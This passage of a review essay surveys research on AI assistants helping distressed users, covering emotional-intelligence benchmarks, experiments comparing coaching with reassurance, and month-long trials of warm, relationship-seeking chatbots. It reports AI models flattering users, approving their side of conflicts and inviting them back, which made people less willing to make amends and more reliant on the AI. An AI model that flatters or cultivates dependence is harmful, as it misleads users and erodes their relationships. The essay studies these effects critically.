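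The categories are too broad to show which strategies the models favoured. The category for suggestions on handling the emotion includes reframing, self-compassion and advice on talking to people. Validation shares a category with reassurance, so the 89.5% figure covers both "anyone would feel that" and "it will all be fine". Endorsement has no separate category. The messages are also artificial because the same three models wrote them, although clinicians removed the six least natural ones.

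### Matching the strategy to the situation

Counting behaviours doesn't show whether a model chooses well between them. Two benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models, try to score this.

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 items in English and 480 in Chinese. Some items have a correct answer, such as which of 62 emotions a speaker is feeling. For others, the model writes a single reply to an upset person, and a judge compares it with another model's reply. These comparisons produce ratings like those of chess players, so a higher number means more wins.

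One set of these comparisons covers emotion regulation, and the judge looks for a strategy that fits the situation and that the user can act on. In one item, the user's father needs risky heart surgery, the family is arguing, and the user hates themselves for being indecisive. A weak reply advises them to gather information and communicate openly. A strong reply responds to the self-hatred by reframing the indecision as care taken out of love for their father, and then helps them plan what to ask the doctor first.

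| Model | Hidden emotions identified, English | Regulation rating, English | Regulation rating, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 23% | 1,602 | 1,312 |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 1,474 | 870 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 1,231 | 1,056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 1,063 | 983 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 567 | 979 |

Recognising an emotion and helping with it are evidently different skills. Of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at identifying hidden emotions in English and the worst at regulation, while Kimi K2 was nearly the reverse. GPT-5 came second at regulation in English and second to last in Chinese. The companies have since replaced most of these models, so the ranking matters less than the lack of any connection between a model's scores on the different tests.

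All nine models had trouble recognizing emotions that people hide behind polite or sarcastic words. A typical mistake was to read restrained anger as hurt. In one item, a junior colleague whose proposal has been called immature asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labeled the speaker as aggrieved, but the experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. The test is harsh, since it offers 62 emotions to choose from and gives no credit for a near miss. The mistake could still matter in practice, because an assistant might offer comfort meant for a hurt user to an angry one who may be about to send an email.

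Lv and colleagues also rated empathy, and they gave high ratings to replies that Chi and colleagues would probably have marked as endorsing. In one example, a woman describes cooking an anniversary dinner for her husband, who came home at ten without a gift, though he had recently reminded a colleague about his wife's birthday. The highly rated replies told her that he had forgotten the anniversary, which she hadn't said. He may well have forgotten, but he might also have been stuck at work, or remembered and not cared. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then listed ways to raise the subject with him, and it came last for empathy in Chinese. The list does sound tiresome, but a test that favours replies for taking up the user's story as warmly as possible will tend to favour endorsement.

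Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all these comparisons and was also one of the models compared. It ranked its own regulation replies in English last, so it probably wasn't strongly biased towards itself.

A single reply also can't test what Bonanno and Burton call responsiveness to feedback, since the user never gets to say whether the suggestion worked. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested this with longer conversations in *CompanionBench*. They trained another model on real chats and had it play 500 different users, exchanging 20 messages with each of 28 assistants. Each simulated user would reveal some things only if the assistant earned their trust, and would withdraw if it judged, lectured or rushed them.

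In one case, a woman about to marry says she is terrified of marriage. The warmest of three sample replies tells her that this is normal and that the couple will be very happy. She answers "mm" and drops the subject. When a reply instead takes her fear seriously, as a fear of giving up her say in decisions, she explains that she is afraid of losing control of her life.

Model judges then scored ten abilities from 1 to 10. For a high score on emotion regulation, an assistant had to read the user's state, offer a suitable strategy as a suggestion, and switch if it didn't help. For a high score on challenge, it had to validate the feeling and then gently question a sweeping attack that the user had made on themselves. These are some of the English results:

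| Model | Validation | Emotion regulation | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.74 | 7.34 | 7.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.71 | 7.33 | 7.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.70 | 7.36 | 7.78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.66 | 7.18 | 7.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.21 | 6.45 | 7.45 |
| GPT-4o | 6.18 | 4.96 | 5.17 |

Of the ten scores, the best models did worst on regulation and next worst on challenge. Every model in the table scored more than a point higher on validation than on regulation. Liu and colleagues describe the most common failure as substituting warmth for substance, and empty encouragement and forced positivity were among the most frequent faults in almost every model. The three models that companies had built for role-play finished near the bottom.

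Among models of similar overall ability, simulated users tended to share fewer of their deeper concerns with those that were better at challenging them, and more with those that were better at staying with uncertainty. This is a reason for caution for developers who want an assistant to challenge people more, but only a tentative one, because it comes from 28 models and simulated users. It fits the usual advice to validate first, since an assistant can't help a user see things differently once they have stopped talking.

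The gaps between the top few models are too small to be meaningful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored every model in the table, including itself, and gave itself the highest mark for challenge by 0.02 points. Liu and colleagues found that another judge, GPT-5.1, favoured models from its own company by about 0.2 points. A bias of that size could change the order of the top models, but it is too small to explain the larger gaps, such as GPT-4o's.

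Nobody has given human friends or counsellors the same test, so it is hard to say whether 7.3 is good. The challenge score applies only when users attack themselves, so an assistant could score well and still agree with everything a user says about their manager.

### Matching the strategy to the person

*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use old conversations to choose help that suits a particular user. Each invented user has two to four past chats about their work and hobbies, which hint at their personality. The model then reads about a distressing event in the user's life and has to respond with the strategy the benchmark counts as right, out of eight that include reappraisal, acceptance, distraction and seeking support.

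The six openly available models did badly, averaging 21% accuracy when they saw only the event, 18% when they also saw all the past chats, and 24% when they worked from a summary of the user. Gemma 3 27B scored 20%, 15% and 25% in these three conditions, and Qwen3-235B, the largest model, scored 25%, 23% and 26%. The researchers didn't test the leading commercial models on this task.

Random guessing would be right about 13% of the time. Seeking support is the correct answer for a quarter of the users in the dataset, so a program that always recommended it would score around 25%, as well as nearly all of these models did.

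More memory doesn't automatically lead to better-chosen help, and a long history may even distract a model from the current event. I would not read much more into the scores, because the answer key is the weakest part of the test. Jiang and colleagues based it on research into which strategies people with different personalities tend to use. For users high in neuroticism, who are prone to strong and lasting negative emotions, the answer marked correct is always either avoidance or suppression (here, pushing unwanted thoughts away).

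Anxious people may well use these strategies more than others, but that doesn't make them good advice, and both did badly in the research on individuals. A model that suggested acceptance to an anxious user would lose a point, even though acceptance is probably the better answer. The researchers warn that the answer key describes populations, shouldn't override what a user says they want, and isn't fit for guiding real people.

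A much better key would be hard to write at present. Psychologists have had little success showing that matching strategies to situations helps in daily life, and they know even less about matching them to personalities. Finding out would require giving real users different kinds of help and checking on them later, which none of these five studies did.

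## Experiments with a single conversation

Some researchers have randomly assigned people to chatbots instructed to give different kinds of help, but most followed up only minutes later.

In the most direct of these experiments, coaching and reassurance made people feel better by about the same amount. The people who got coaching then coped better with a second upset on their own and felt less need for the AI. Other experiments suggest that AI-guided reappraisal helps a little, though perhaps no more than a writing exercise, and works slightly better when combined with validation. Hardly anyone has tested acceptance.

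### Coaching and reassurance compared

Wang (2026), in *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, asked 380 adults in Guangzhou, China, to recall a recent everyday event that had upset them, such as a disappointment or a misunderstanding. They then chatted with GPT-5.5 for three turns. Everyone saw the same interface and knew they were talking to an AI, but the model had one of two sets of instructions:

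| Coaching | Reassurance |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge and name the user's emotion | Acknowledge the user's emotion |
| Invite the user to consider another interpretation | Soothe the user repeatedly, with personalised reassurance |
| Help the user choose one coping step they could manage | Stress that the AI will still be there and willing to listen |
| Emphasise the user's own ability to handle the situation | Encourage the user to come back to the AI for comfort |

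The coaching instructions combine the reframer with the planner and leave much of the work to the user. The reassurance instructions resemble the soother and include the invitation to come back. They don't tell the model to claim that it is conscious or to discourage people from seeking human support.

After a three-minute break, the participants all read about the same second setback. They rated how bad they felt, wrote how they would interpret the situation and what they would do, and then rated their feelings again. They had no AI for this part, so the drop between the two ratings measures how well they recovered on their own.

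| Outcome | Coaching | Reassurance | Size of difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief after the chat, in points on a 7-point scale | 1.67 | 1.61 | 0.10 |
| Unaided recovery from the second setback, in points | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Quality of the written response (0–12) | 7.92 | 7.56 | 0.27 |
| Confidence in handling the feeling (1–7) | 5.09 | 4.59 | 0.57 |
| Perceived need for the AI (1–7) | 3.31 | 4.32 | 0.97 |
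| Reliance intentions (1–7) | 3.05 | 3.68 | 0.65 |

The difference in relief is not statistically significant, and the estimate rules out an advantage of more than about 0.16 points for coaching or 0.05 for reassurance. Reassurance therefore didn't work faster than coaching. Participants also rated the two versions as equally helpful and almost equally warm.

The advantage of coaching appeared once the AI was gone. The second setback upset both groups equally, but the average person in the coaching group then recovered more than about 70% of the reassurance group. Perceived need for the AI differed even more, with one group's average just above the midpoint of the scale and the other's below it. Average intention to rely on the AI was below the midpoint in both groups, even among people who had been invited back.

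### Weak points in the comparison

The reassurance instructions told the model to encourage people to return, and participants then answered a questionnaire about whether they would need to. Some may have repeated what they had just read. To check this, Wang had two coders pick out the questions closest to the wording of the instructions, and recalculated the results without those questions. The gap in perceived need shrank from 1.01 points to 0.74 and the gap in reliance intentions from 0.63 to 0.41, so repetition probably explains only part of the effect.

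Wang wrote both questionnaires for the study, and nobody knows yet whether a high score predicts what a person will do later. The study tested behaviour only at the end, when participants chose between continuing alone with general written guidance and getting another reply from the AI. In the reassurance group, 37% chose the AI, compared with 28% in the coaching group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.063). People who scored higher on perceived need were more likely to choose the AI, which is some evidence that the questionnaire measures something real.

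The unaided task also favoured the coaching group, because it required an interpretation and a plan, and coaching had just taken them through finding another interpretation and choosing a step. The raters who scored the written responses didn't know who had been in which group, but they gave points for what the coaching group had just practised. That practice may still help the user who lost a project if they get a second bad email ten minutes later. The experiment can't show whether they would remember it days later.

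Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so without an untreated group it can't show how much of the relief would have happened anyway. It also can't show whether coaching improved people's unaided recovery or reassurance made it worse. An assistant that only reassures people would be harming them if reassurance worsened their recovery, but would only be missing a chance to help if coaching improved it.

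The biggest gap is the lack of a version of the assistant that soothes people warmly without inviting them back. If people who talked to that version felt as little need for the AI as the coaching group did, the invitation would be the cause of the problem, and a company could fix it by deleting the invitation. If they felt as much need as the reassurance group, the comfort itself would be the cause, as it can be when people repeatedly seek reassurance from each other. For now, the evidence against inviting users back is stronger than the evidence against comforting them.

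The participants' average age was 25, and Wang excluded severe events such as bereavement and abuse. Wang planned the analysis in advance, but the plan is an internal record that outsiders can't check as they could a public registration. Wang cautions that the results concern short-term intentions, not emotional dependence.

### When an assistant takes the user's side

For reassurance, Wang instructed the model to comfort people but not to agree with their account of events. Agreement has its own harmful effects, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

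In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged that the person who posted about the conflict was in the wrong. The participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns. One version of the model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the other disapproved of them.

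The table gives the estimated effect of approval, compared with disapproval, in points on 7-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated author also varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
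| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, taking the initiative to improve things, or changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

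The same reply therefore made people less willing to repair a relationship with another person and more willing to use the AI again. Suppose the user has also sent a bitter message to the colleague who now has their project. If the assistant approves of the message, the user may lose an ally at work and will probably still think the advice was good. Participants often described the approving models as "objective" or "fair", much as readers in Chi and colleagues' study often failed to notice when a reply favored one side.

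The paper's title mentions dependence, but Cheng and colleagues measured only a reliance intention.

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where they are also harder to interpret. Nobody had judged who was at fault, and some of those 800 people may not have owed anyone an apology. If a manager has been mocking someone for months, it is not a harm for that person to become less willing to apologise to them. The results for imagined conflicts are easier to interpret, but only to the extent that one trusts a Reddit forum's judgement of who was at fault.

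The experiments also had no neutral version, so disapproval may have pushed people towards apologising as much as approval pushed them away from it. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. This could make it hard for an assistant to validate a feeling without seeming to endorse the user's account. "Anyone would feel humiliated by that" takes no position on the manager, but the user may hear it as "your manager was wrong". It would probably help if the assistant said it had heard only one side.

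An assistant can avoid these effects and still be warm. In one of the experiments, what the reply said about people's actions affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but whether its style was warm and informal or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference. The approving replies were also less likely to consider the other person's point of view, so a friendly question about how the colleague might have seen things could be a good place to start. Cheng and colleagues didn't test such a question on its own.

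### AI-guided reappraisal

One way to begin reappraising a situation is to ask how somebody else saw it. Several studies have tested chatbots designed to help with reappraisal. Earlier chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa relied on scripted exercises that couldn't adapt much to what users wrote (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026, *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*).

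They tried a more flexible version with 100 employees of a large US technology company. GPT-4o asked each employee 11 questions about something stressful at work. The first seven covered what had happened, the person's most troubling thought, and how that thought made them feel and behave. The last four were about whether the event justified such a strong reaction, how seeing it as a challenge might change the person's response, what opportunities it offered, and how this new view might help next time. The chatbot could acknowledge an answer or ask for more detail, but it had instructions not to give advice or offer its own interpretation.

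Average stress about the situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. The employees also came to see stress as somewhat less harmful, but how demanding they found the situation and how able they felt to cope with it did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group. The employees' messages, analysed with software, became less negative towards the end, as would be expected because the last questions ask about opportunities.

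Some employees came up with useful ideas during the reappraisal exercise. One, who was anxious about presenting to customers in a second language, decided to use automatic captions and leave pauses for questions, which is problem solving rather than reappraisal.

Others described problems with the chatbot, and several of these pull in opposite directions:

- **Structure.** The fixed order of questions helped people organise their thoughts, but it also made the chatbot seem scripted, and some felt it asked for things they had already said.
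- **Length.** Sessions took 23 minutes on average. This was too long for people with a simple problem, while others wanted more time to explain a complicated one.
- **Empathy.** Some people found the chatbot kind, and others were annoyed that it mimicked a feeling it couldn't have.
- **Validation.** Many liked having their feelings and efforts confirmed. One noted "lots of validation" and thought a challenge might have been better.

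One employee complained that explaining the situation again made them relive it. This is a real risk when the chatbot asks seven questions about the problem before any about seeing it differently. In Thomas Denson's experiment, people who wrote about the causes of an event that had angered them stayed angry. Someone who quit after the seventh question would have done the upsetting part of the exercise without reaching the questions about seeing the problem differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had no data on people who dropped out, so they couldn't tell how often this happened.

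*Rewriting the Self* (2026) tested the opposite approach, in which the AI writes the new interpretation for the user. Negative feelings fell by an average of 0.61 points on a five-point scale, and about 61% of participants reported a decrease. One man's main problem was outside his control, and the AI's version had him say that he could find ways to stay connected and supported. He dismissed this as "empty talk". An employee in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly complained that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable and wanted a solution.

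According to the theory about control, reappraisal should suit problems that a person can't change, so these two people were probably objecting to particular interpretations that overstated their control. An assistant might avoid this by asking whether anything can still change before it suggests a new perspective. Another participant in *Rewriting the Self* wanted several interpretations to choose from, which would also leave more of the reappraisal to the user.

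Neither study compared a ready-made interpretation with one that users worked out for themselves. The studies also had different participants and measured different things, so the higher figure for ready-made interpretations (0.61, against 0.29) does not show that they work better.

### What happens with a comparison group

The benefits of chatbots look smaller when researchers compare them with a control group. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* combined four studies of chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy. Compared with control groups, the chatbots had a small effect on negative feelings, of 0.21 standard deviations.

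*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a writing exercise in 258 people, mostly in the UK, who had a specific problem in their relationship. Half talked to Amanda, a version of GPT-4o instructed to act as a relationship therapist, validate, ask one question at a time, and hold back advice until it had exchanged at least ten messages with the person. The other half practiced reappraisal by writing about a recent disagreement and then considering how a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone would see it.

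Both the chatbot group and the group given a page of writing prompts improved on 13 of 14 measures by the end of a two-week follow-up. For example, they felt less distressed about the problem and communicated better about it. The chatbot group did better on one measure, a pattern in which one partner presses for a discussion and the other withdraws, but only immediately after the conversation. Otherwise, the two groups did about equally well.

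Users rated Amanda highly, at 4.19 out of 5 for usability and 3.99 for therapeutic skills, but no one could have predicted from these ratings that a writing exercise would do as well. Answering questions might suit some people better than writing on their own. But the result suggests that some of the relief people get from an assistant comes from putting the problem into words.

Many couples may have made up within two weeks anyway. The trial didn't include a group that did nothing, so it can't show whether the two exercises helped equally or didn't help at all.

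The trial also revealed a safety problem. Researchers who read the conversations found three in which the chatbot should have explored a possible risk, but it did so in only one. When one person wrote that they felt like "just giving up", the chatbot didn't ask what they meant. The trial had already screened out people with recent thoughts of suicide, which an ordinary assistant can't do.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In a preregistered randomised trial with 254 adults in the US and UK, a single session with a chatbot that helped people reappraise a breakup led to a sustained reduction in distress. A breakup may be particularly well suited to reappraisal because it usually can't be undone, but people can still change what they think it means about them. The user whose appeal has failed is in a similar position.

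Reframing might also help people who aren't upset. In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues tested four chatbots, one of which used reframing, with 2,922 people. They measured happiness and a sense of meaning, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to help someone who feels humiliated.

### Does validation make reappraisal work better?

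Evidence from human helpers suggests that people accept a new perspective more easily if someone validates their feelings first. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih tested whether validation improves reappraisal by an AI. They asked 1,208 US employees to write about a recent incident at work that had made them angry, then discuss it with GPT-4o for at least five rounds.

In all four groups, the model helped people reinterpret the incident. In two of them, it also named and validated their emotions in each reply. Two groups knew they were talking to an AI. The other two thought they were talking to Emily Carter, a human expert the researchers had invented and given a fake LinkedIn profile.

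| Supposed helper and type of reply | Fall in anger, in points on a 7-point scale | How successful people thought it was (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, reappraisal only | 0.92 | 3.44 |
| AI, reappraisal with validation | 1.18 | 3.82 |
| Human expert, reappraisal only | 1.24 | 4.03 |
| Human expert, reappraisal with validation | 1.49 | 4.30 |

When people knew they were talking to an AI, validation reduced their anger by an extra 0.26 points, an effect size of about 0.2. The reduction was almost the same for people who believed they were talking to Emily Carter. Validation had no significant effect on other negative feelings, such as being nervous or afraid. This fits the suggestion in *The who and what of validation* that validation helps less with fear, though Li and Shih asked only about events that had made people angry.

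Validation also made people feel more attached to the AI, but it didn't significantly increase their wish to continue the conversation. On this evidence, a small amount of validation is unlikely to make users want to talk to an assistant for much longer.

The effect may not be due to validation alone. Li and Shih also instructed the model to share the user's feelings, with sample lines in which it felt hurt too or remembered feeling the same way. An assistant can't honestly say these things. They would have needed another group to show how much of the benefit remains when the assistant says only that the anger makes sense. The model also validated people in every reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether validation has to come first.

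*Beyond the Assigned Label* describes an experiment in which 187 people had one session with a mental health chatbot that gave either empathetic or rational advice. The style of advice had no significant effect on how empathetic the chatbot seemed, how satisfied people were or how much they felt the session had helped. This is only weak evidence against Li and Shih's finding, because a comparison between two groups of about 90 people would usually miss an effect as small as 0.2.

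### Knowing that the helper is an AI

The table above also shows that people's anger fell by 0.32 points more when they thought a human was helping them reappraise, even though GPT-4o wrote the replies in every group. That is slightly more than they gained from validation.

The true difference may be smaller. Li and Shih removed 87 people who didn't believe that Emily Carter was human. Those people had probably been less impressed by the conversation than the people who remained, and the researchers had no reason to remove such sceptics from the AI groups. In the experiment with 187 people, some participants were also told that they were talking to an AI and others were left to think it was a human, but the label made no significant difference.

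People's doubts about AI don't seem to protect them from bad advice. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the same reply lower and trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their minds about who was right just as much. An assistant may therefore be less able than a person to comfort someone, but just as able to mislead them.

People also judge human help more favorably when they only imagine being offered it. For the undergraduate thesis *Interpersonal Emotion Regulation and AI*, Fox (2026) asked 211 people to imagine that a romantic partner, a friend or an AI chatbot had offered to help them regulate an emotion. They rated how helpful, validating and manipulative the offer seemed, and how much shame it would cause. Fox expected partners to do best, friends second and AI last. Participants rated offers from both partners and friends better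 than offers from AI.

This is encouraging for the connector, which sends the user to a friend. However, the offers were imaginary, and a real friend may be asleep or tired of the subject. People who turn to an assistant at night may have nobody else to ask, or may not want a friend to know.

The results may also depend on whether people choose to talk to an AI, as real users do, or are assigned to, as in most experiments. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests that this affects how AI support compares with human support. Experiments that assign people to an AI may therefore underestimate how much it comforts those who would have chosen it.

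### The missing experiment on acceptance

None of these experiments had an assistant help people accept a feeling, and no published experiment appears to test this separately from other kinds of help. Wang's coaching instructions came closest by having the model acknowledge and name the emotion, but the model then moved on to changing it.

*The Thinking Therapist* (2025) is about training a language model to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy, a treatment that teaches people to let feelings be present. But even if a model follows a therapy's methods well, their effect on an upset user may still be unknown.

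Other studies combine acceptance with other methods, so its effect can't be isolated. PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* describes a 12-week trial of Kai, a tool that combined acceptance with cognitive behavioural therapy, mindfulness, journaling and several other methods. A review, *The Emerging Roles of AI in Self-Directed Stress Management*, lists a 2023 trial by Sun and colleagues with 107 participants, some of whom had mindfulness-oriented conversations with a chatbot. They tended to believe that the conversations had reduced their stress, with an average rating of about 3.6, where 3 was neutral. Mindfulness usually involves acceptance, but it also involves training attention, and this chatbot was also meant to encourage exercise.

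The gap matters because acceptance may be easier than reappraisal for a tired user, and an experiment that ends with the conversation could miss any later benefits.

Wang's design would be a good basis for a proper test. A third group could talk to an assistant that validates the feeling, asks where they notice it, and suggests letting it be there for a few minutes without deciding what it means. Everyone would then face the second setback alone, with a follow-up a week later. The researchers would need to ask people how upset they were and how harshly they judged themselves for being upset.

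## Trials lasting several weeks

Wang's participants chatted with an AI for three turns and faced a second setback a few minutes later. Real users may come back every day, and habits take longer than a few minutes to form, so a few research teams have paid people to talk to a chatbot daily for three weeks or more.

In these trials, ordinary chatbots did little or nothing to improve people's mental health or social lives, but after a month of talking to an AI about personal matters, people were more inclined to do it again. Chatbots built to treat depression and anxiety have had better results, though usually compared with people who were still waiting for help. No published trial appears to have assigned people to different regulation strategies for weeks, so nobody knows how a month of coaching compares with a month of reassurance.

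### A dial for warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race, to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 90% stayed to the end.

The trial was mainly about what the researchers call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model jokes, shows a personality, claims to have feelings and experiences, and acts as if it cares where the relationship is going. Developers can produce this behaviour with written instructions, but users can undo it by asking the model to behave differently.

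Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. Researchers can push all the model's replies in the same direction by adding the same list, called a steering vector, to those numbers each time. The team derived theirs from thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other distant. They could then add the vector in different amounts or subtract it. The trial used five settings of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (its normal behaviour) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking).

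The steering was hard for users to override. When simulated users told a strongly steered model to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool, its style shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The style of models given only written instructions shifted by about four points.

However, the warmth dial also changed how sycophantic the model was. In tests that went slightly beyond the range used in the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. People who got a warmer model probably also got one that agreed with them more. Unlike the study by Cheng and colleagues, this trial can't separate a friendly style from approval of what people had done.

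Kirk and colleagues also assigned people at random to a subject. Half discussed their own lives, choosing from topics in health, career and relationships, and half debated UK policy. Half of all participants had a model that remembered earlier conversations. People noticed the memory, but it made little difference to the results.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when someone keeps opening an app that stopped being fun months ago.

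Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. They measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. The table shows the average effects of two of the factors they randomized, in points on 100-point scales except in the last row.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking model, compared with a distant one | Emotional topics, compared with political ones |
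|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.06 |

The gap in ratings shrank over the trial, which the averages don't show. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because the novelty had worn off and partly because people had come to like the distant models more. A company that tested both in single conversations would have overestimated how much its users would enjoy the relationship-seeking model a month later.

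Sadness at the end of the week, by contrast, was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models and rose faster with them over the month, while people's sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting the AI and liking it. But much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, and people are often a little sad when something they have done daily for a month ends.

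The higher reliance scores among people who discussed emotional topics don't clearly show greater attachment. The measure combined whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice that week. People have few occasions to act on a debate about UK policy, so those with emotional topics would have scored higher even if they weren't more attached. Their greater interest in future AI companionship is better evidence, because Kirk and colleagues accounted for each person's initial interest.

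Enjoyment, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth of +0.5, and the model at +1 put people off somewhat. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to about +0.3, slightly below the peak.

The researchers tested behaviour by telling people that the servers would soon shut down and offering them the chance to say goodbye to their AI, for no extra pay. Altogether, 44% did so, though some were probably just being polite. The rate was highest with the moderately relationship-seeking model, but it was also raised at the coldest setting, so relationship-seeking and distant models didn't differ significantly overall.

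### What four weeks did for people's health

Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Neither score differed discernibly between people who had a relationship-seeking model and people who had a distant one. The estimated difference in emotional health was close to zero and precise enough to rule out a benefit of more than about 0.05 standard deviations, which few people would notice.

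Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood more during conversations, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but that advantage shrank over the month. This is roughly what we would expect if a soothing assistant were slightly more pleasant to talk to each night but left the user no better off by the end of the month.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy. The difference was statistically significant but only 0.06 standard deviations. If it is real, it would hardly matter to any one person, but it is evidence against the idea that most people benefit from talking daily about their feelings with a general-purpose AI.

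Kirk and colleagues used a second study to find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or merely failed to help. In that study, 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered the health questions again about a month later. Compared with them, people who debated policy for four weeks had better emotional health, and people who discussed emotional topics had about the same. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something better for them.

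That is a reasonable guess, but participants were not randomly assigned to have one session or a month of them. Although the two studies recruited from the same pool, people willing to sign up for 21 sessions may differ from people who agree to one. The comparison between emotional and political topics within the four-week trial doesn't have this problem.

The emotional conversations were also artificial, because participants had to pick an emotional topic every weekday, even when nothing was wrong. The user who lost a project writes to an assistant because something has happened. Looking for a worry to discuss on a good day might well make someone feel worse. Regular conversations of this kind could also have turned into co-rumination, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

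### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide a minority who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% liked it less but wanted it more, which the researchers call a sign of dependency formation.

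This last profile was about 4 percentage points more common among people with relationship-seeking models than among people with distant ones, or about one extra person in every 23. The difference was one extra person in 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model were compared with people who discussed political topics with a distant one. The second figure is closer to what users of companion apps experience.

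One in 23 would be a lot of people if it applied to an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. But the profile is much weaker than emotional dependence. It depends only on the direction of change, so it could include someone who found the AI slightly duller by the end and was slightly sorry to lose it. Nobody checked whether these people were distressed a month later or had stopped calling their friends. The trial also compared against a deliberately cold model, which few companies would release. I would treat the figure as a warning about the direction of the effect, because the trial can't show how many users would develop a real problem.

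### One trial in three papers

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the other large trial together. They asked people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, and to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. The final sample was 981 people.

Three papers report on those same 981 people. Any quirk of that sample affects all three, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

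The main report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes a trial that measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the version revised in October 2025, the assigned conditions had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot for longer did worse.

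Some accounts of the trial still in circulation, including OpenAI's summary, are based on the first version of the analysis, and the revised version is more reliable. In the first version, non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users. That would be surprising, since one would expect personal conversations to be riskier.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combines the trial with data from ordinary ChatGPT users. In both, the heaviest users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and had less contact with other people. But nobody was assigned to be a heavy user, so loneliness could have led people to talk to the chatbot for longer just as easily as longer use could have made them lonely. OpenAI describes these links as correlations.

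Phang and colleagues also report that voice was associated with better wellbeing once they controlled for how long people used the chatbot. But voice may have affected how long people used it, and adjusting for something that happens after random assignment can create a difference that the assignment didn't cause.

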